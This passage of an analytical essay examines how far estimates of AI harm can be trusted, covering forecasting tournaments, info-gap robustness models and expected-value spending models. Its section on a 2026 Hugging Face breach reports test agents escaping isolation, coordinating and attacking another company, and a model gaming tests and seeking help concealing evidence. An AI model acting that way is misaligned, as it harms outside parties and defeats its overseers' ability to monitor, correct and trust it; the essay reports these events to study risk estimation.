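Measurements of harm are rare. Hong and colleagues ran one of the few randomised trials, which tested whether language models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The main outcome was completing a whole sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of those with a model did, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, those rates correspond to four people and five people. When the researchers pooled results from the separate tasks, they estimated that a model made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. Even a precise result would be far from enough to estimate the harm from an attack.

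Estimates of the worst harms rest almost entirely on opinion. In 2022 the tournament's participants estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Hadshar, who summarised these results with the institute, gives medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, a ratio of about 8. For extinction by 2030 the medians were 0.0001% and 0.02%, a ratio of 200. If there is a right probability, at least one of these two medians is wrong by a factor of 14 or more.

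Medians also hide most of the disagreement. After excluding seven people, a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that the 5th and 95th percentiles of individual answers for 2100 were about 0.0001% and 37%, a nearly 400,000-fold difference. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a different survey, in December 2024, that asked about extinction or extreme disempowerment. He remarks that non-experts can usually trust a consensus but that there isn't one here.

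In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. Their median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Experts in the 2022 tournament had put the chance by 2100 at 12%. The two panels contain different people, so the drop needn't mean that anyone changed their mind. The institute also asked four leading AI models about the same kind of event, and their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

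People disagree much less about smaller harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also based on the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%.

Some critics think the figures for extinction aren't estimates at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that the figures aren't based on any validated model or method and make vague fears look precise. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, partly agrees. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as calling a 10% chance "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The tournament results support the critics on one point. Forecasters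 who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly, so a good short-term record doesn't show whose long-term figure to believe.

The probability of a harm also depends on what people do to prevent it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarised in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), reports the judgments of 272 experts. With no further intervention, they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or something comparable. With sensible, cost-effective precautions, five kinds remained above 10%. The categories overlap, so their probabilities should not be added together. If governments take the precautions and no catastrophe follows, the original warning may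 look like a forecast error even though it was sound.

Large disagreements don't always matter to a decision. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to avoid different disasters. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although their median estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of 8. They might well have disagreed about whether to build a particular system.

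### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

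METR published the findings of its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, published about two weeks before the attack, described similar behaviour, though not in this test. The model had exploited flaws in tests to find out what they were checking for, and OpenAI had told METR of attempts to get another copy of a model to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, because this suggested it would also catch something worse. That seems less reassuring now that OpenAI has taken a week to trace an attack by its own agents.

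People had foreseen AI hacking in general, but METR's assessment gave no probability for the hazard that materialised, which was agents escaping from a test and attacking another company. METR stated its conclusions in words and didn't mention whether OpenAI had a figure of its own. The 2026 panel had named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a major AI-driven disaster, but a probability for events that kill 50 people or cost $100 billion doesn't tell us the chance of a smaller break-in.

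A fuller list of hazards might have helped, but only if it had included hazards that don't involve misuse. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems. These agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that their own developer had set, and nobody had misused them, so a list of malicious users and their aims would not have covered the attack.

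Lists of possible outcomes have the same weakness. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This was much of what the question was about, but the forecast remains unresolved because both models had already been released.

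The breach may not even lead people to raise their estimates. Barrett and Baum cite research showing that people who think of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened come to see the future risk as higher, while those who think of it as a disaster that didn't happen see the risk as lower. A laboratory that sees the breach as having done limited damage could become more confident, even as the same evidence alarms its critics.

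### Do the errors add or multiply?

An additive error is about the same size whatever the estimate, such as 20 units either way, while a multiplicative error is a factor, such as double or half. Intervals around measurements look more multiplicative. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. The upper end is 188 minutes above the estimate and the lower end is 87 minutes below it, but each differs from the estimate by a factor of 2.2. The interval in the laboratory trial also extends by the same factor in both directions, in this case 1.9. Statisticians often build intervals for positive quantities this way, so part of the pattern comes from their methods.

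The disagreements in the 2022 tournament fit neither description. The table gives the median probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe or extinction by each date.

| Outcome and date | Superforecasters | Experts | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
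| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |

Ratios describe the disagreement better than differences do, but no single ratio fits all of it. For each outcome, as the date gets later and the event becomes more likely, the difference between the estimates grows and the ratio shrinks. An analyst who took the factor of 8 for extinction by 2100 as typical would therefore badly underestimate the ratio for 2030.

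A developer who never considered a hazard has in effect estimated its harm at zero. No multiple of zero gives the harm that occurred, so a model in which errors are proportional to estimates can't represent this error.

### Is harm harder to estimate than benefit?

The gaps between AI estimates are larger for harms than for benefits, but the two can't be fairly compared. Those for benefits run from factors of about 2 to 8, while those for harms run from about 6 to 200 between groups and to hundreds of thousands between individuals. The benefit figures compare a plan or a proxy with an observed result, whereas the harm figures compare opinions about rare events that nobody has observed. The laboratory trial, which did measure something related to harm, has a narrower interval than any of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol figures. Outside AI, forecasts of a benefit from carbon capture were wrong by factors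 of 32 and 60.

How hard an outcome is to estimate seems to depend more on how rare it is than on whether it is good or bad. In the 2026 survey, experts forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be about 1.5 times as high if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. For a global catastrophe by 2030, they put the factor at 12.5. Cybercrime is harmful but common, and the FBI counts the losses every year. A project's everyday harms may therefore be no harder to estimate than its benefits, but its catastrophic harms are harder, and its most extraordinary benefits may be too.

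This gives only limited support to the error scales in the example, where A's harm estimate is more uncertain (60) than its benefit estimate (40). With a critical value of 30, a robust satisficer picks B, but she would pick A if the scale for A's harm were below 40. If A's possible harms are mostly ordinary, the evidence gives no reason to prefer a scale of 60 to one of 35.

These cases also aren't a random sample of AI estimates, because people write about forecasts that failed badly, and many of the estimates that guide real projects stay inside companies. Even a complete record wouldn't supply the missing bound. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was less than five times the lower. Anyone who took that ratio as the limit on the uncertainty in METR's measurements would have been wrong by June 2026, when one of the intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol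 had an upper end almost 900 times its lower end.

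## Can errors in AI estimates be modelled as a fixed proportion?

An analyst can't determine from past forecasts of AI how large to make the error scales for projects A and B. A common response is to let every estimate err by the same fraction, to avoid judging whether A's harm is less certain than B's, or by how much. But assuming equal fractions is also a judgement about the errors, and in the example it changes which project is more robust.

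### Known margins and unknown fractions

An engineer who says that an estimate is good to within 20% is giving a bound on its error, and the decision-maker here has no such bound. If the 20% margin did apply to every estimate in the example, A would be worth between 44 and 96 and B between 28 and 52, and maximin and minimax regret would both pick A.

The fixed-proportion model leaves the fraction unknown. If a quantity has the estimate ũ and the true value u, the model allows

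|u − ũ| ≤ h × |ũ|, for every h ≥ 0

Each error scale therefore equals its estimate, so the scales are 100 and 30 for A and 50 and 10 for B. *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2017) derives this model as a special case of a more general one, in which the analyst knows the shape of the "envelope" around the estimates but not its size. The analyst may choose any shape, and giving the envelope the same shape as the estimates produces the fixed-proportion model.

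Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management*, used the fixed-proportion model to compare plans for saving the Sumatran rhino. They estimated the probability that each of four threats was causing the decline, and the probability that the population would survive for 30 years under each plan. For simplicity, they gave all these probabilities the same unknown fractional error. Captive breeding looked best on the estimates, but a new reserve could withstand larger errors.

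That ranking changed because the probabilities of the four threats had to add up to 1. Captive breeding was most promising if the cause was poaching. If poaching was less likely than estimated, another threat had to be more likely, and captive breeding would do very badly against chance accidents in a small population. Equal fractional errors alone couldn't have changed the ranking, because they would have cut every plan's worst score by the same proportion.

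The model is simple, and it gives the same answer whether the analyst counts in dollars or millions of dollars. Harp and Vesselinov measure errors in the flow of a contaminant relative to the expected flow, so their robustness figure, the largest fractional error that a clean-up plan can tolerate, has no units. The model also seems to require few assumptions, since it needs no information beyond the estimates.

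Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi (2019), in *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems*, conclude that info-gap theory needs less information than other methods. Their table covers about sixty studies, all but three of which used some form of envelope. Most of the studies treated either prices or quantities of power as uncertain, but not both. This matters because the choice of error scale doesn't affect the ranking of options when they all depend on the same uncertain quantity. An electricity retailer, for example, faces the same market price however it plans to buy, so doubling the error scale halves the robustness of every plan. But the choice between A and B depends on four separate estimates, so the relative sizes of their error scales can affect the ranking.

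### Same estimates, different choice

Under the fixed-proportion model, A's lowest possible value at horizon h is 100(1 − h) − 30(1 + h), or 70 − 130h. B's is 40 − 60h. So

robustness of A = (70 − Vc) / 130

robustness of B = (40 − Vc) / 60

For someone who needs 20, A's robustness is 0.385 and B's is 0.333, so she picks A. With the earlier scales, which express a judgement about each estimate, A's was 0.5 and B's was 1.0, so she picked B. Only the error model has changed, since her requirement and all four estimates are the same.

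A unit of h means something different in each model, so only rankings can be compared between them, not the figures themselves. A becomes more robust than B when the requirement passes 32.5 under the judged scales, but 14.3 under the fixed-proportion model. The two models therefore rank A and B differently for every requirement between those values.

At h = 1, the judged scales allow errors of 40% in A's estimated benefit and 200% in its estimated harm, and errors of 20% in B's estimated benefit and 100% in its estimated harm. The scales therefore combine two separate claims, that errors in proportion to the estimates are twice as large for A as for B, and that they are five times as large for harm as for benefit.

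Doubling A's errors is enough by itself to make B the choice again. If A's errors are twice as large as B's but harm is no harder to estimate than benefit, A's robustness at a requirement of 20 falls to 0.19 while B's stays at 0.33. If harm is five times as hard to estimate but A's errors are no larger than B's, both projects have a robustness of exactly 0.2. So the claim that harm is harder to estimate, which past forecasts support only weakly, doesn't determine the choice.

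B becomes more robust than A once A's proportional errors exceed B's by about 15%. A ranks higher under the fixed-proportion model only because that model assumes people understand an ambitious system about as well as a limited one. Ben-Haim himself observes that an innovative technology may have a wider range of possible adverse surprises than a tried one.

The model can even rank a project higher because it is bigger. Suppose a laboratory proposes to build B on ten times the scale, with an estimated benefit of 500 and harm of 100. For someone who needs a value of 20, B's robustness rises from 0.333 to 0.633, because its estimated value is now much further above the requirement. But the proposal adds no evidence about how the system behaves at that size, and most engineers would trust the estimates less.

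Changing the error model has also changed the ranking of options in a published comparison. Technion's *Environmental Regulation* summarises a 2012 study in which Chisholm and Wintle compared two uses of land in South Africa, conserving the native vegetation or planting pines. The returns depended on the prices of carbon and water. When both prices had the same relative uncertainty, the plantation was more robust for modest requirements and conservation for demanding ones. When Chisholm and Wintle allowed the carbon price to be substantially more uncertain than the water price, conservation became the more robust investment. They advised later users to include what they know about the uncertainties, or at least to justify treating them as equal.

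### Equal errors and ignorance

Chisholm and Wintle call equal relative uncertainty a "no-information" model, but it isn't clear that the name fits, because an analyst who knew nothing about the errors wouldn't know that they were equal in relative terms.

Ben-Haim makes a very similar objection to the principle of indifference, a rule in probability that gives equal probabilities to possibilities about which nothing is known. In an example he takes from John Maynard Keynes, the density of a substance lies somewhere between 1 and 3 grams per cubic centimetre. If every density is equally likely, the chance that it is at least 1.5 is three-quarters. But an analyst could also describe the substance by the volume of one gram, which lies between one-third and 1 cubic centimetre. If every volume is equally likely, the chance that the density is at least 1.5 is one-half. Ben-Haim concludes that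 ignorance can't be expressed as a probability.

The fixed-proportion model also gives different ranges depending on whether the analyst writes a quantity or its reciprocal. If the estimated density is 2 and the error is at most 50%, the density lies between 1 and 3. The same estimate expressed as volume per unit mass is 0.5, and an error of up to 50% puts it between 0.25 and 0.75, which corresponds to a density between 1.33 and 4.

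When the chance of disaster is small, the same proportional error can give very different ranges for it, depending on whether the error applies to the chance of disaster or the chance of safety. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance of disaster. An error of up to 50% in that figure puts the chance between 0.5% and 1.5%. If the developer instead reports a 99% chance of safety, an error of up to 50% means the chance of safety could be as low as 49.5%, and the chance of disaster as high as 50.5%.

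Robustness also depends on how the analyst itemizes the estimates. B's benefit of 50 might be a gross benefit of 80 less running costs of 30. If the analyst lists those two figures separately and lets each err by the same fraction, B's total error scale doubles from 60 to 120, and its robustness at a requirement of 20 drops from 0.333 to 0.167. The analyst can correct for this only by judging each error scale separately instead of always using the estimate as the scale.

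### Overestimates and underestimates

A fixed proportion treats overestimates and underestimates very unequally. Suppose a developer estimates a risk at 1% and is wrong by a factor of ten. If the risk is really 10%, the error is 9 percentage points, or nine times the estimate, so the model covers it only if h is at least 9. If the risk is really 0.1%, the error is 0.9 percentage points, and h = 0.9 is enough.

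The same happens with the 2022 tournament's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. If the starting estimate is the superforecasters' 0.38%, h must be 6.9 for the range to include the experts' 3%. If the starting estimate is the experts' 3%, an h of only 0.87 is needed to include the superforecasters' figure.

The same h applies to every estimate, so an analyst who wants to allow for a tenfold underestimate of a small risk has to allow for absurd errors in the benefit as well. At h = 9, A's benefit could be anywhere from −800 to 1,000, and neither project could guarantee a worthwhile result. A's robustness of 0.385, however, covers a rise in its harm from 30 to only 41.5. If part of that harm is a disaster with an estimated probability of 1%, the guarantee covers a real probability of no more than about 1.4%.

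### Hazards that nobody estimated

In a fixed-proportion model, a hazard that no one has thought of is estimated at zero, and it stays at zero however large h is. If OpenAI's plan for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach gave no figure for such an attack, allowing for proportional errors of any size in the plan's other figures would not have accounted for it.

A's total harm isn't zero, so the model includes some allowance for surprises, which is 11.5 units at h = 0.385. But the allowance grows with the harm the analyst has already listed, so a developer who has looked hard for hazards gets a larger allowance than one who has hardly looked.

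Modelling errors as a fixed proportion of estimates can make a project look more robust when the analyst overlooks a hazard. Suppose A's estimated harm of 30 consists of 20 from accidents and 10 from misuse. If the analyst forgets about misuse, A's nominal value rises to 80 and its total error scale falls to 120. Its robustness at a requirement of 20 then rises from 0.385 to 0.5. Under judged scales, leaving out misuse would also make A look better by raising its estimated value, but the error scale wouldn't shrink with the estimated harm.

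Regan and colleagues mention that conservationists tried captive breeding for the Sumatran rhino, and it failed to increase the population. One possible reason is that the estimates were wrong, which the info-gap analysis deals with. Another is that the original decision analysis left out some relevant states. Allowing for larger errors in the states it listed wouldn't have fixed that omission.

### One cause behind benefit and harm

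The fixed-proportion model lets benefit and harm err separately, although both may depend on how capable the system turns out to be. Suppose that A's capability is k times what its developers expect, that its benefit grows in proportion to k, and that its harm grows with the square of k. A more capable system might do more damage in each incident and also find its way into more uses. The square is an assumption for the sake of the example, and no study has measured it. A's value is then

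100k − 30k²

At k = 1 this is 70, as before. It peaks at 83 when k is about 1.67, then falls, becoming negative above k = 3.33. If B's harm follows the same pattern, B's value is 50k − 10k².

| Capability relative to estimate (k) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | −80 | 40 |

A is worth more than B until capability reaches 2.5 times the estimate, and less after that. Exceeding that threshold is a serious possibility for AI, because forecasters have often underestimated capability.

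When errors in benefit and harm are modelled separately, A's worst case always combines a lower benefit than estimated with a greater harm. That combination couldn't occur if capability were the only source of error. Modelling the errors separately is therefore too pessimistic about some states, but it also hides the state that should worry A's developers most, in which benefit and harm both exceed their estimates.

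Ben-Haim's ellipsoidal sets can represent part of the connection. An analyst can tilt the ellipse so that errors in benefit and harm tend to go in the same direction. With fixed-proportion scales and no tilt, the robustness figures at a requirement of 20 are 0.48 for A and 0.39 for B. With a strong tilt, equivalent to a correlation of 0.9, they rise to 0.67 and 0.49, because extra harm now usually comes with extra benefit. But a tilted ellipse describes a straight-line connection, in which A's extra benefit grows in proportion to its extra harm, so it can't represent harm overtaking benefit as the system becomes more capable.

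### Other error models

One way to repair the fixed-proportion model is to add a fixed amount to the error scale for harm, to cover hazards that nobody has listed. A harm estimated at zero could then still occur. The size of the addition matters less than the difference between projects. If A and B get the same addition, A stays ahead at a requirement of 20, however large the addition is, because the same amount is larger relative to the smaller project, B. B overtakes A if the addition for A is more than 20 plus two and a half times the addition for B. An analyst might well think that an ambitious system has enough unlisted hazards to justify that difference, but she would have to explain why.

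A multiplicative error model treats overestimates and underestimates equally. Let F be an unknown factor of 1 or more, and let each quantity lie anywhere between its estimate divided by F and its estimate multiplied by F. A risk estimated at 1% then needs F = 10 whether the true value is 10% or 0.1%. The benefit can never turn negative, and it no longer matters whether the analyst records density or volume. Multiplying a 1% probability by 200 gives an impossible 200%, but applying the factor to the odds avoids this. A hazard estimated at zero remains at zero, so the model also needs a fixed addition.

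If the estimates of benefit and harm can be wrong by the same factor F, A's worst value is 100/F − 30F and B's is 50/F − 10F. For someone who needs a value of at least 20, A can tolerate a factor of 1.52 and B a factor of 1.45, so A is slightly more robust. If A's harm could instead be wrong by F², because nobody has much experience of what such a system might do, its worst value would be 100/F − 30F². A would then tolerate a factor of only 1.35, and B would be more robust. But if B's harm could also be wrong by F², B would tolerate only 1.33, and A would again be more robust, though very slightly.

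Errors can also be one-sided. Ben-Haim (2010) uses a one-sided fractional error for an economic quantity that could drift upwards but isn't expected to fall. Assuming that harm can only exceed its estimate doesn't change robustness, which depends only on unfavourable errors. If benefits could never fall short of their estimates, A's robustness at 20 would be 1.67 and B's would be 2.0. That assumption would be hard to justify, because past benefit estimates for AI have been wrong in both directions.

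The table gives the results for a requirement of 20. The first three rows show values of h and the others show factors, so figures can be compared only within a row. The third row adds 40 to the error scale for A's harm and 5 to the scale for B's. In the last row, capability is the only source of error and may be up to F times higher or lower than expected.

| Error model | A | B | More robust at 20 | A is more robust above |
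|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged scales | 0.50 | 1.00 | B | 32.5 |
| Fixed proportion | 0.385 | 0.333 | A | 14.3 |
| Fixed proportion, with additions for unlisted hazards | 0.294 | 0.308 | B | 21.4 |
| Common factor | 1.52 | 1.45 | A | 15.8 |
| Common factor, A's harm squared | 1.35 | 1.45 | B | 25.2 |
| Common factor, both harms squared | 1.35 | 1.33 | A | 18.4 |
| Shared error in capability | 3.12 | 2.28 | A | 14.7 |

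B comes out ahead in every model that gives A larger errors than B relative to its estimates, and in no others. As long as the analyst treats both projects alike, it makes little difference whether the errors add or multiply, or whether the model links benefit to harm. The disagreement is almost entirely about whether people understand A less well than B.

### Evidence for error scales

Ben-Haim advises choosing the smallest or strictest family of sets consistent with what the analyst already knows. For AI projects, the most useful knowledge would be a record of earlier estimates and their outcomes. A laboratory that has released several limited systems could compare the benefit it predicted for each with the benefit its customers got. If those predictions were typically wrong by 20%, an error scale of 10 for B's benefit of 50 would be reasonable. The laboratory would need a similar record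 for ambitious systems before it could defend a scale of 40 for A.

Repeated measurements can also help, but they cover only part of the error. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would support an error factor of about 2.2 for the length of tasks the model can do. It doesn't measure how much anyone will gain from those tasks or what damage the model might do while doing them.

To allow for unlisted hazards, an analyst could check how much of the damage from earlier systems came from events that weren't on their hazard lists. If the share was a quarter, that would be a reason to add something of the same order to the damage estimate for the next system. Lists drawn up for very different systems would be a poor guide.

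An analyst may not need a figure for every scale. Under the fixed-proportion model, if the requirement is 20, she needs to know only whether A's proportional errors are more than about 1.15 times B's. This threshold rises to 1.85 for a requirement of 30 and 3.2 for 35. Ben-Haim's observation about innovative technologies suggests which project has larger errors, but not how much larger. At 20, that is nearly enough. If A relies on methods that nobody has used on a project of that size, it is hard to believe that its proportional errors are no more than 1.15 times B's. At 35, the analyst would need much stronger evidence to prefer B.

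Such evidence is harder to find when less is known about a system. A new kind of system has no close predecessors to provide a record of errors, and the people who know least about it have to say how much less they know. *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) lists "arbitrary error model parameterisation" among four concerns about info-gap in practice. Another is that users bring in ideas of plausibility ad hoc. Sniedovich quotes both concerns on his website, in *Third and Final Call for The Reassessment* (The Spin Stops Here!, 2013).

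Hayes made a sharper version of the point in 2011, which Sniedovich repeats in *Second Call for The Reassessment* (The Spin Stops Here!). Some analysts turn to info-gap theory because they are too uncertain to specify a probability distribution. Hayes warned that they may be disappointed to find they still have to specify how plausible different values are.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that info-gap theory makes such judgements unnecessary. But it isn't a reason to prefer the fixed-proportion model to judged scales, because equal fractions are also a judgement, usually one that nobody has defended. Judged scales at least show the reader what the analyst believes about each estimate. However, a developer who wants to build A can easily get that result by making A's scales small. Someone with no stake in the project should therefore set the scales, preferably before anyone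 calculates which project is more robust.

### When a fixed proportion is good enough

The fixed-proportion model is adequate when every plausible alternative gives the same ranking. In the table, A is more robust than B under all seven models if the requirement is between 32.5 and 70, the point at which A's robustness reaches zero. B is more robust under all seven if the requirement is between zero and 14.3. A funder who needs 10, or one who needs 35, could therefore use the fixed-proportion model and reach the same choice with much less work. For a funder who needs 20, the ranking depends on the model, so she should decide how much less reliable A's estimates are than B's before she relies on any of the figures.

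The test depends on which alternatives the analyst counts as plausible. Suppose she raises the judged scale for A's harm from 60 to more than 100 and keeps the others. B is then more robust even at a requirement of 35. The new scale implies that an error large enough to double B's harm, from 10 to 20, could more than quadruple A's, from 30 to over 130. That would be far-fetched for two similar coding assistants, but it may be plausible for a system unlike anything its developers have built before.

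## Would putting probabilities on the errors do better?

Every rule so far has depended on a judgement about which errors are more credible. Someone who has to make that judgement anyway could state it as probabilities and then choose the project with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. Economists usually choose this way, and so do Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in.

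### The case for stating probabilities

A laboratory has to choose an option, even if that option is to wait, and each option makes sense only under some assumptions about the errors. On the original estimates, A is worth 30 more than B. Someone who cares only about the average outcome should therefore prefer B only if she expects A's shortfall from its estimate to exceed B's by more than 30. If she doesn't write down the difference she expects, nobody can challenge it.

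Leonard Savage gave this argument a formal basis in 1954. He proved that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she had definite probabilities and maximised expected utility, where utility measures how much she values each outcome. People who prefer Ellsberg's known urn whichever colour wins break one of those conditions, which a Bayesian would call a mistake.

Expected value also accounts for every possible outcome, including how badly a project might fail, which robustness doesn't measure. If the errors in each estimate average out to zero, A's expected value is 70 and B's is 40, however large the errors are. Large errors give no reason to prefer B unless they are lopsided. A funder who makes hundreds of small, independent grants would lose about 30 per grant by always picking the safer project. A laboratory making one choice that could ruin it can't rely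 on the average, but it can use a utility function that gives extra weight to ruinous losses.

Probabilities also come with a rule for updating them as evidence arrives. Barrett and Baum note that analysts can start with expert judgement and then update it with data. Suppose an expert's opinion about serious incidents carries as much weight as a record of one incident in 20 systems, or 5%. If the next 30 systems have no serious incident, the estimate becomes one in 50, or 2%. The robustness formula has no comparable rule for reducing the error scale after 30 systems without a serious incident.

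### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies expected utility to AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend on preventing it from killing everyone. In his model, a typical person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of about ten years, extinction occurs with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. She chooses x to maximise

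u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u is the utility of consumption, V is the value of the rest of her life and β discounts the future. She should keep spending until the consumption she gives up matters as much as the extra chance of survival. Jones rearranges this condition into

s / (1 − s) = (responsiveness of the risk to spending) × (risk) × (value of life)

where s is the share of income she spends on safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 times average yearly consumption. If the risk is 1% and falls by 0.01% of itself for each 1% increase in spending, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

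The best level of spending is far higher in the full model. Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, that no amount of spending could remove more than half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the welfare of people already alive. The table gives the results when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

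| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

He also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in 33% of the runs, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

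The recommendation depends heavily on a probability that experts dispute. With the other assumptions unchanged, the model's recommended spending is zero if the risk is below about 0.24%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2050 was 0.03% among superforecasters and 1.1% among experts. These estimates cover a longer period than Jones's decade, but putting them into his model anyway gives no spending for the superforecasters' estimate and about 17% of GDP a year for the experts'.

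Jones treats 1% as a cautious figure, since a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers gave medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, lists reasons to distrust such surveys, including overconfidence and the wording of the questions. Lashkari also asks what the money would buy. Most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops, so a society can't choose its safety spending and its pace of development separately. This second doubt seems more serious to me than the first, because surveys offer some evidence about the risk, whereas the figure for how much of it spending a year's GDP would remove is an assumption.

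### Building a probability from its parts

An analyst can estimate the probability of a catastrophe with a fault tree, as Barrett and Baum recommend, rather than take it from a survey. The analyst puts the catastrophe at the top and works down through the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins alternatives. In their simple tree for superintelligence, a catastrophe requires that such a system is possible, someone builds it, it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and it acts unsafely. People could build it directly or build a simpler AI that improves itself. It acts unsafely if its goals are unsafe and nothing deters it.

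The figures in this example are invented. If the two ways of building the system have independent chances of 20% and 30%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. Suppose the chance that the system is possible is 80%, that it gains a decisive advantage 10%, that its goals are unsafe 50%, and that nothing deters it 50%, each given the earlier steps. Multiplying all five figures gives a 0.88% chance of catastrophe. Critics can use the tree to see which step they dispute, but errors in the steps also multiply. Halving each of the five figures would divide the answer by 32.

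An event tree works forward from a starting event to its possible outcomes, with a probability on each branch. Barrett and Baum use one to spread the chance of a breakthrough over the years from 2015 to 2100. They suggest asking AI experts which steps matter and forecasting experts how long such steps usually take, since few people are good at both. They warn against averaging the estimates of experts who disagree about fundamentals, because the average hides what they disagree about.

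These trees give a probability but not how much harm the disaster would do, so Barrett and Baum look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed objective. They suggest that research on safety measures could be more cost-effective than giving up superintelligence, depending on the details. Suppose giving it up would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% at a cost of 90, while research would cut it to 0.7% at a cost of 3. Research costs a tenth as much for each unit of risk removed. But if the objective is a risk below 0.5%, only giving up the technology achieves it. Someone still has to decide whether the lower risk is worth the extra 87, and that decision implies at least a rough value for avoiding catastrophe.

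### When the average has no limit

Jones can calculate an expected value because his model puts a finite value on life. Without such a limit, the calculation can fail. Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this happens when a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. An analyst can ignore outcomes beyond some point and still get roughly the right answer if the tail is thin, but there may be no such point if it is fat.

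Weitzman thinks fat tails are hard to avoid when people know little about extremes. People learn about ordinary outcomes from experience, but not about outcomes far outside that experience. An analyst who doesn't know how widely outcomes vary has to average over many possible spreads, and the widest spreads supply most of the probability far from the centre. Using 22 published studies and a rough allowance for further releases of greenhouse gases, Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%, though he called these figures "wildly uncertain".

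Weitzman's result is known as the dismal theorem. Under common assumptions about risk aversion, the expected benefit of one more unit of future consumption is infinite, so people today should apparently give up almost anything to secure it. Weitzman avoids this conclusion by limiting how bad a catastrophe can be, using a figure like the value of a life but for civilisation as a whole. The analysis then depends heavily on that figure.

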